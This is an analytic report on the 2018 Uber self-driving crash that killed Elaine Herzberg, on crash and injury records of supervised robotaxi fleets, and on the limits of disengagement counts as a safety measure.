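The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, which had street lighting and a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
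| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a vehicle, again stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Predicted that this vehicle would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
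| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the automation off |

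Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software did not predict her movement correctly. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. A new object classified as unknown had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay still. Two positions half a second apart would have shown that something was moving across the road, but the classification kept changing before the software could use them.

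The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road among a pedestrian's possible goals outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

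The dashboard tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, so even an operator who glanced at it would not have learned that the software was failing to interpret what its sensors detected. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

### The operator as the emergency brake

Uber called the one-second delay in braking *action suppression*. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently.

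After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if hard braking would have made the crash less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car alerted the driver when suppression began, but the NTSB's final report states that it gave no alert at that point.

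The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Full braking at the 0.92 g that police measured for that car on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Uber's software could not brake that hard, and it also limited how fast braking could build up. Even without the one-second wait, the car would still have been doing roughly 30 to 35 mph when it reached Herzberg's path. The limits on braking therefore mattered as much as the wait.

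Uber relied on the operator in the situations where the software would not act. It also expected the operator to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. This instruction reduces unneeded takeovers, but it leaves the operator less time to react because they have to wait until the danger is plain.

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. These features worked when a person drove the car but were switched off when Uber's system drove, which left the safety driver as the only backup. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

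Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed the pedestrian system was designed for. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

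The simulated warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds. Even without the braking, the warning would have alerted the operator with more than a second left to respond.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017. She had completed its training, had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of that year. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test her for drugs. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, a count that, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), includes both laps that night.

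The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of her 39-minute trip on public roads, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. A car doing 45 mph covers more than 500 metres in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Tempe police counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

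Investigators and Vasquez disagreed about what she was looking at. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its logs show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The difference matters less for judging the safeguard than for judging her conduct, because her eyes were off the road in both versions.

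The car requested one takeover during the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash. The system announced that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She switched the automation back on after another ten seconds. Nothing suggests that this takeover was urgent, but Vasquez could evidently still respond to an alert even though she looked down a third of the time. In the crash, the system gave no alert until it was too late.

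The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after so many uneventful laps, but the evidence is indirect. The glance data cover a single trip, so they can't show whether her attention had faded over the months or had been poor from the start. The distraction also doesn't fit a simple vigilance decrement, since the 26.5-second look came well before the crash and she had brought a competing task with her, having put the phone in place before leaving the garage.

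### From two people to one

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars.

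Some people who had worked in the programme told Wired they had heard that the technology was improving, and others that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Managers were pressing for more mileage, and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, said a lone driver would normally supervise only the more mature versions of the software. He and his colleagues were uneasy about the change to lone drivers.

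The driver and the second person, the tagger, had talked constantly, although the tagger also worked on a laptop and so was not a full second lookout. The driver called out cyclists, pedestrians and signs, and the tagger confirmed whether the system had detected them. This routine gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road and made any lapse obvious to the tagger. It also checked the software's detections against what a person saw, which nobody was doing on Mill Avenue.

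Two operators whom Uber dismissed for taking photographs with their phones told Wired that they wouldn't have done so with a colleague in the car. They had an interest in blaming the policy, but their account fits the other evidence. One of them, Adam Caplinger, broke the rule on his first day alone. He reported himself for taking a picture at a red light, and managers showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. His case suggests that self-reports are a poor way to measure inattention, even when the operator is honest.

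Uber could already check whether operators were watching the road, because each car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors seldom reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and Uber had no record of how often they checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Because checks were so rare, 18 is a minimum. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash, and her award was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. With the evidence it was collecting, Uber could have rated an inattentive operator as highly as an attentive one until something went wrong.

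Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers about the car programme. According to Wired, he complained that operators seemed poorly trained and had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He urged Uber to put a second operator back in every car and to run far fewer cars.

### How much time an attentive operator had

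The crash could be a failure of this operator or of the whole arrangement, depending partly on whether an attentive person could have prevented it. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was in a gentle bend approaching an overpass, and drivers in a bend tend to look along their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left the bend 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site. Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left.

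From these two starting points, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. To stop before reaching her, the operator would have had to apply the brakes fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight.

That limit looks too strict. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a steady rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If the hazard is a distance $D$ away, the latest moment to start braking is

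$$t = \frac{D - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and could brake at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), so it needed 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres before it had to brake, which it would cover in 2.7 seconds at 44 mph.

The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, which it gives as 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact, though it does not show its calculation. For the moment of first detection, 5.6 minus 2.1 is 3.5 seconds, exactly the limit it gives. For the start of the straight, 3.9 minus 2.1 is 1.8 seconds, which matches its 1.9 within rounding. This method subtracts the full stopping time, $v/a$, whereas the distance formula subtracts only half of it. In effect, the method assumes that the car keeps its full speed while braking, but a car that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its initial speed and so covers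 half the distance.

The 2.7 seconds is slightly too high, because brakes take a moment to reach full force. Both figures also depend on when the operator could have seen Herzberg. According to Phoenix New Times, Tempe police estimated that 85% of motorists would have seen her from 143 feet, which is much less than the 243 feet at the start of the straight.

| Operator first sees Herzberg | Distance | Latest full braking, NTSB | Latest full braking, from stopping distance |
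|---|---|---|---|
| When the radar detected her | 107 m (350 ft) | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
| On entering the straight | 74 m (243 ft) | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| At the police's sight distance | 44 m (143 ft) | not given | 1.1 s |

The answer depends more on the sighting distance chosen than on the formula. In a night-time test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew that someone would be there, while an operator on a seventy-third lap had no such expectation. The NTSB's investigators judged that the streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough, and that the dashcam video, in which she appears only two seconds before impact, made the road look much darker than it was.

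An operator who matched the 0.83-second average reported for California's test drivers would have met all three limits, if noticing the danger took no extra time. The 2.72-second average for requested takeovers would have been too slow for the NTSB's limit on the straight and borderline for the other. After seeing Herzberg, the operator would also have had to decide that the car wasn't going to brake. The typical high-trust driver in the Gothenburg experiment acted 1.1 seconds before reaching the object. In Tempe, that was about the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car.

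Even a response too late to stop the car could have helped, since half a second of full braking would have cut the impact speed by about 10 mph. Phoenix New Times reported that police deemed the crash avoidable because, by their calculation, braking would have given Herzberg another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet when she needed only 2.1 to get clear. I would put little weight on a margin of about six inches. The NTSB's wording, that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, seems about right, because some attentive operators would probably have hit her too.

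### Cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

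Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects to this ranking. The NTSB itself says people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, so Green concludes in *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez did what people predictably do in the situation Uber had created. He argues that investigators tend to pick the last person who could have changed the outcome and call that person the cause. Uber had much more time and knowledge with which to prevent the crash, and Green thinks Herzberg had a better chance of avoiding it than Vasquez did.

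Parts of this argument are weak. Green says the automation should have requested a takeover in good time, as a Level 3 system would. But Uber's procedures required constant monitoring and did not guarantee a warning before every emergency. Occasional wandering attention is easier to excuse than looking away for a third of the trip in a job that banned phones. And Herzberg's mistake doesn't excuse the safeguard's failure, since the car was on a public road, where people sometimes cross illegally.

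The criticism of the ranking is stronger. The NTSB's case against the operator is that she would probably have avoided the crash if she had been attentive. Volvo's simulations support a similar claim about the emergency braking that Uber had switched off. If an attentive operator and active emergency braking would each probably have saved Herzberg, naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and leaving the disabled braking to the findings is a convention of accident reports. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but readers are likely to take "probable cause" as doing so.

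Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings and added a statement accusing the company of "complacency" too. He argued that Uber had removed the second person because testing was going well, just as the operator had stopped watching because the car drove well. The comparison is useful because a company can become overconfident in its operators without anyone noticing, as long as the automation rarely needs them.

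### The prosecution

The police chief at first suggested that the crash had been unavoidable, but her department's investigators later called it "entirely avoidable", according to Phoenix New Times. The case was taken over by Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county, who found no crime by Uber as a company but left open a charge against Vasquez. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates criticised the decision to hold only the person behind the wheel accountable.

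Vasquez's lawyers argued in a motion that Uber should have seen the crash coming and had knowingly put the public and its own backup drivers at risk in order to compete, according to Phoenix New Times. The case never went to trial. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The defence had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. NHPR reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

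At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also given her the job of recording events on the tablet, although she wasn't doing that when the car hit Herzberg. Her lawyer said that with one person in the car, a crash had been bound to happen eventually. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much sustained attention the law can demand of a safety driver. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The time available suggests that a slower response would have been enough if she had been watching the road.

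### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It again put two people in each car, as every developer testing in Pennsylvania was doing by the time of the NTSB's report. The driver now only had to watch and take over when necessary, while the passenger recorded events and served as a second lookout. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited driving to four hours per shift and required a break after two hours, instead of after four and a half as it had before the crash.

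Uber also stopped relying on the operator alone in an emergency. Its engineers changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so the factory warning and emergency braking could stay on. They removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake even when this could only reduce the force of a crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. They also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing at any point on the road. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

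The simplest change was a speed limit of 25 mph. At that speed, a car with the same brakes can stop in 7 metres. An operator who saw Herzberg from 74 metres would have had about six seconds to start braking, more than twice as long as at 44 mph. This extra time doesn't depend on the software recognising anything, and it would have covered many of the shorter glances at a phone, though not the 26.5-second one.

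These measures addressed most of the failures in Tempe. Uber introduced them within nine months, which suggests that most had been technically feasible before the crash. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after removing action suppression, but it was testing at a much lower speed, so this doesn't show that suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

The NTSB issued six recommendations. Developers could then submit safety self-assessments voluntarily to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The NTSB asked the regulator to make these mandatory and to evaluate them, including how developers planned to monitor their operators. It asked Arizona to require an application for testing, with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. IEEE Spectrum reports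 that the state's existing oversight committee had met only twice. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to adopt similar reviews, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but in letters that December it asked the recipients to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). Its case page lists all six recommendations but not the NTSB's assessment of any response. Uber had expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, in January 2021.

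## Crash records of test fleets with a driver on board

One fatal crash isn't enough to estimate a crash rate. Counting crashes over millions of supervised miles helps only partly, because when a safety driver takes over in time, there is no crash to report. To measure what the driver contributed, someone has to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all from Waymo, counted every contact, however slight, between the company's cars and anything else on the roads around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the driver's seat during 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody in that seat between January 2019 and September 2020. For each time an operator took over, they also simulated what would have happened otherwise.

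### Replaying a takeover

The method is called *counterfactual simulation* because it starts from a real event and changes one thing about it. Waymo gave its simulator the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment before the takeover, and let the same version of the driving software continue driving for a few seconds. The researchers then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with another road user. At first, they left the other road user's recorded movements unchanged.

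An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind, whose driver never had a reason to brake, runs into it. In such cases Waymo replaced the recording with a model of how people respond to unexpected events. The model includes a response time and limits on braking and steering, with different versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

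The model produces one response for each situation, although a real driver might react faster or be looking at a phone. Waymo's researchers also had to judge when to assume no response at all. In one event, a car came towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

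These assumptions matter a lot because takeovers were common. In simulation, 27 takeovers led to a contact that the operator had avoided, and more than 99.9% led to none, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. If one in a thousand of the others would have ended in contact because a road user was inattentive, the number of contacts that operators prevented would roughly double.

### What Waymo's operators prevented

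With an operator aboard, the cars had 19 real contacts, or one every 320,000 miles. Adding the 27 simulated contacts gives 46, or one every 130,000 miles, so by Waymo's estimate the operators prevented nearly 60% of contacts. The driverless cars had one contact in 65,000 miles. The combined rate of real and simulated contacts would produce about half a contact on average over that distance, so one contact is almost no evidence of whether the simulation is right.

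Two of the real contacts happened after the operator had taken over. Simulation suggested that both would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues classify these two by their simulated outcomes, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
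| Pedestrian or cyclist ran or walked into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually while it was stopped or slowing, and a safety driver can do little about that. The operators did much better with conflicts ahead or to the side. In four of the simulated events, for example, another driver tried to pass on the right as the Waymo slowed for a right turn. The software would have turned into the other car's path, but the operator took over each time.

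Of the 31 events that weren't rear-end collisions, between four and six happened on the road, depending on the type of the two reclassified contacts. Operators therefore failed to prevent a contact in roughly 13% to 19% of these events. Some of these contacts weren't lapses by any reasonable standard. In one, for example, a vehicle reversed into the Waymo at under 3 mph. But the calculation, like the takeover logs from production cars, leaves out dangerous errors that the operator missed and that ended harmlessly, perhaps because another driver braked.

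### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates within one city. They counted a supervised car's crash if the car was driving itself or the automation had switched off immediately beforehand. The supervised cars belonged to Waymo, Cruise (then General Motors' robotaxi company), Lyft and Amazon's Zoox.

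| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber trips with human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated, with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless trial | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless trial | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

The table isn't enough to conclude that supervised automation was about as safe as an Uber driver, or that removing the safety driver made no difference at Waymo and a large one at Cruise, though its figures appear to show both. Uber drivers may not report every scrape to Uber, while test companies had to report any damage. Two studies that monitored ride-hail cars directly found human drivers had 36 and 50 crashes per million miles, which would make the supervised cars look much safer than people.

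Waymo's 14 driverless crashes are compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 24 per million miles. The supervised figure also mixes companies and software of different maturity. A company removes the driver once it thinks the system is ready, so safety drivers tend to supervise the weaker versions. They could prevent many crashes, and the cars they supervise could still crash more often than the driverless cars that follow.

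Location also affects the crash rate. Waymo's supervised cars around Phoenix had about three contacts per million miles, a fifth of the San Francisco rate, even though Schwall and colleagues included contacts too slight to cause damage.

In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes (18%), the automation was switched off just before impact. These crashes are the clearest sign of failed takeovers in the California data. Chen and Shladover attribute them to the automation because it created the situation, but their count doesn't separate takeovers that came too late from those that made matters worse. In about half of all the supervised crashes, the automated car was standing still, so a takeover would rarely have helped.

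### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Because of this 30-second window, companies must still report a crash if the driver takes over at the last moment.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed these reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents, then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation driving. Many of the duplicates arose because Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that employs its test drivers, both had to report the same supervised crash. Teoh and colleagues then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only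 22%.

| Operator listed in the report | Crashes a person might report to police | Automated car was the striking vehicle | Automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the vehicle | 41 | 1 | 3 |
| Driver and remote operator | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| None (all Waymo) | 64 | 11 | 10 |
| Remote operator or assistant (all Cruise) | 41 | 6 | 9 |

Across all rows, cars with a driver on board were the striking vehicle in 4 of 53 crashes (8%) and cars without one in 17 of 105 (16%), a difference that could easily be chance. The first and third rows alone show a larger gap, 1 of 41 crashes for supervised cars against 11 of 64 for driverless Waymos, but they leave out the second row, which also describes cars with a driver. The direction of the difference matches Waymo's simulations, in which operators mostly kept their own car from getting into a collision ahead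 or to the side but could not stop others from running into it.

Comparisons of this kind can't give a crash rate because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes mileage for its driverless cars only, and Teoh and colleagues used it to calculate that those cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. That difference can't be credited to safety drivers, since the cars had none.

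Companies also write the narratives from which Teoh and colleagues judged who hit whom. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much the companies' wording matters by having a language model classify the narratives and comparing its answers with the damage locations recorded in the same reports. The damage indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them, even though it was instructed to use only the point of contact. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but they rely on the same narratives.

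Injury figures have a different bias. Jang found that the car had no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes, compared with 3% of supervised ones. A supervised car also always carries a safety driver who can be hurt, so supervised crashes would produce more injuries even if they were no more violent.

Reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies previously had to report almost any physical contact, but the damage threshold is now closer to the one for ordinary police reports, so a fall in reported crashes after that date would be poor evidence of better supervision. NHTSA (2026) describes an analysis of 1,493 crashes in which its staff recorded whether a safety driver was present and whether the automation was still engaged at impact. Those two facts could identify crashes that followed a takeover, although they wouldn't show whether the takeover was late.

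### Injuries without a crash

A test car can hurt its safety driver without hitting anything. In August 2026 TechCrunch reported on injury records it had obtained from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. According to *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), the records showed at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Most involved hard braking or sudden swerves, and the drivers suffered whiplash, sprains and back pain.

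Transdev reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026). One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no clear reason. Richman describes a Waymo driver who missed 175 days after the car braked hard for children in its path, which may well have been the right response. In another case, a Waymo unexpectedly reversed, and the spinning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Drivers who keep their hands close to the wheel can take over faster, but they can also be hurt if the car turns it unexpectedly.

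Zoox drivers said that their modified Toyota Highlanders braked for debris that wasn't there, and that a complete system shutdown could stop the car abruptly even at high speed. They told TechCrunch that the hard braking was continuing in July 2026. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that there were few injuries for the millions of miles driven. Waymo pointed to its tens of millions of miles with human operators. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) adds that injuries rose as companies drove more test miles, so the total alone doesn't show that the software got worse. Some of the injuries at Waymo happened at its depots.

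A safety driver can hardly correct needless braking. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 mph has lost 15 mph after 0.83 seconds, the average reaction time that California's test drivers reported. By the time the driver responds, the jolt has already happened and anyone following closely may have hit the car. This has apparently happened to Zoox. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Zoox Highlanders braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese account of the injury reports. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to change the software, and NHTSA later closed the case.

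### How far this offsets the laboratory findings

The fleet record only partly offsets the laboratory findings. It is good evidence that trained operators can prevent most front and side collisions, at least under Waymo's conditions. Waymo chose people with good driving records, restricted phone use and continually monitored operators for drowsiness. Uber also banned phones, but it rarely checked the video of its operators before the Tempe crash. The Waymo result is therefore better evidence for well-run safety driver programmes than for safety drivers in general.

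The conflicts were also of a kind that is easier for an operator to handle. Nearly all of Waymo's 47 events involved a mistake by someone else, such as running a stop sign or cutting across a lane, and an experienced driver has seen such mistakes many times. In the Gothenburg experiment and in Tempe, by contrast, the car kept driving towards something it should have avoided. Schwall and colleagues found no event, real or simulated, in which the Waymo left the road, hit a fixed object, or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's operators therefore seem to have had almost no chance to show whether they would catch the kind of error that killed Elaine Herzberg.

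A low crash rate also doesn't show that operators reliably catch the software's serious errors. If the software made one error every two million miles that would cause a serious crash unless the operator intervened, an operator who missed half of these errors would have a serious crash every four million miles on average. A fleet with such operators would still have about a one in five chance of driving Waymo's 6.1 million miles without a serious crash.

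## Disengagement counts as a safety measure and how they are gamed

Serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet can hardly measure its own rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. A fleet that drives $n$ miles without a death can claim, with confidence $C$, that its death rate is no higher than $F$ per mile if

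$$n \ge \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Companies testing in California drove a combined total of a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). At that pace, they would need about 30 years to drive 275 million miles.

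Disengagements happen far more often than crashes, and California made companies report them from 2014, so journalists, investors and campaigners used disengagement counts instead of crash counts to judge safety.

### What companies had to report

Under California's legal definition, a disengagement counted only if the technology had detected a failure or if the test driver had to take control immediately for the car to operate safely. For cars without a driver, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

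The reports were due by 1 January each year. They gave the miles driven in automated mode and described where and why each disengagement happened. The published score is a simple division:

$$M = \frac{\text{miles in automated mode}}{\text{reported disengagements}}$$

According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 (one per 7,635 miles) and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second half (one per 20,110). The totals work out to one disengagement per 12,221 miles for the year.

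### The 2019 figures

The table combines figures from Claims Journal and from The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. The disengagement counts for Waymo and Aurora are calculated from the published rates.

| Company | Automated miles in California, 2019 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 0.076 |
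| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | 0.082 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | about 142 | about 94 | 10.6 |

Waymo, Cruise and Aurora all rejected the disengagement rate as a measure. Waymo said on Twitter that the rate "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system can do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called the disengagement reports "woefully inadequate" for most purposes other than the DMV's, and said it was a myth that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, said that using the rate as a benchmark of progress was misguided and that the quality of the miles mattered more. The DMV's spokesman also said the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

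Waymo had earlier cited disengagement rates as evidence of progress. *Accelerating pace of learning* (Waymo, 2017) presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 safety-related disengagements per 1,000 miles as a marked improvement in the company's technology, and Waymo (2019) announced a further drop to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. The rate improved again in 2019, so Waymo wasn't dismissing the measure because of a bad year. But Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, had some reason to call a few of the industry's objections "disingenuous". He also thought companies weren't properly explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

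The 8% difference between Waymo's and Cruise's rates means very little, because chance alone could easily produce it with about 110 and 68 events. Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's. Chance can't explain that difference, but worse software is only one of several possible explanations.

### How the score can change while the car stays the same

Leave aside the failures that the software detects itself. Suppose it makes $E$ dangerous errors over $m$ miles. The safety driver misses a share $\kappa$ of them, and also takes over $P$ times when nothing bad would have happened. If the company reports a share $r$ of all these takeovers, the score is

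$$M = \frac{m}{r\,\big[E(1-\kappa) + P\big]}$$

Only $E$ describes the danger from the software, and even $E$ depends on the roads. A company can raise $M$ by reducing $r$ or $P$. $M$ also rises with $\kappa$, because a driver who misses an error does not take over, and a driver who was asleep would cause no disengagements.

A company can improve its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads, because drivers usually intervene less on motorways and in less populated areas. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also used suburbs or motorways. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 300 miles in a city and every 3,000 miles on a motorway. If it drives 80% of its miles in the city and the rest on motorways, it averages one takeover per 366 miles. If it drives only 20% in the city, the same software averages one per 1,071 miles, nearly three times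 as far.

**Narrow readings of the definition.** Whether a company reports a disengagement can depend on how it interprets "safe operation". Cruise did not report stops behind a taco truck and a bus. A stopped car isn't about to hit anything, so a company can argue that safety did not require a takeover, even though the software failed to find a way to continue.

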